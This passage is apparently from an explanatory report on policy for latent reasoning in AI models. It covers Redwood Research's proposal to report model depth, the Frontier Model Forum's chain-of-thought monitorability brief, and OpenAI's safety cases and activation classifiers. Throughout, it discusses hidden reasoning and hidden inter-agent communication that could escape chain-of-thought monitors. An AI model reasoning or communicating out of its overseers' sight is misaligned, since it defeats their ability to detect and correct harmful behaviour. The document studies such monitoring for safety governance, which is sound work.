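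Redwood Research acknowledges that the reports would reveal some intellectual property, but considers this justified by the public interest. It also acknowledges that depth barely reflects hidden communication between agents, so companies would have to describe that separately. Depth also doesn't capture improvements from training, so Redwood suggests comparing gains with and without written chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a new method raises the no-CoT score by more than past trends would predict from the overall gain, it may be increasing hidden reasoning in particular.

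Interviews with employees are weaker evidence than inspecting the model's code, because an honest employee may not know about every change. Redwood also doesn't define a "significant" increase in depth, so a company could choose a definition that its next model satisfies. A fixed ratio would be harder to manipulate, although any ratio would be somewhat arbitrary.

Developers had already endorsed a looser principle in January, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until other methods of inspecting models offer similar insight. The Forum considers the loss of monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, but says other considerations may override its recommendations.

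All else is rarely equal. A company will usually consider latent reasoning because it expects better performance, and the brief doesn't specify how much performance the company should give up. It also doesn't define the "long sequences of reasoning" that a standard transformer can't perform without writing. A model with two loops still needs its chain of thought for long enough tasks, so its developer could claim to follow the recommendation while doubling the depth.

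Others might object that the principle is too strict. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as process supervision, which trains a model on the quality of its reasoning steps. The Forum's hedged wording avoids this problem but makes the recommendation hard to enforce.

### What developers rely on

Developers' own safety policies rely mainly on measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The shared elements include testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities and specifying when tests must take place.

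OpenAI's statements from 2026 follow the same approach. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its safeguards. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The initial guidelines, as The Indian Express summarises them, concern alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. One of them directly protects premise 4 by keeping the chain of thought hidden from automated graders.

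By November, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, and requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It described using several layers of protection so that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Astra's system card reports measured results, including the model's no-CoT time horizon and controllability. Pachocki's remark about GPT-4, the best-known public use of depth, is too vague to support a safety case.

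OpenAI's proposals for regulation also focus on capabilities. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules. Such rules would cover a dangerous model however many layers it had, but they could come too late for Redwood's purpose, which is to examine a risky design before it becomes a capable product. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones, whereas Redwood also wants reports on prototypes.

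Some developers have prepared for the point when inability arguments no longer work. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it was capable of causing a catastrophe, so the safety cases had to rely on other reasons to consider it safe.

OpenAI is also reducing its dependence on written reasoning. Help Net Security reports that the company runs classifiers on the activity inside its models at every token, as well as examining their actions and available reasoning. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. If the classifiers work well, they could detect some harmful reasoning that never appears in the text, which would make a hidden increase in depth matter less. But the classifiers would need separate evidence that they are reliable, which a bound on depth can't provide.
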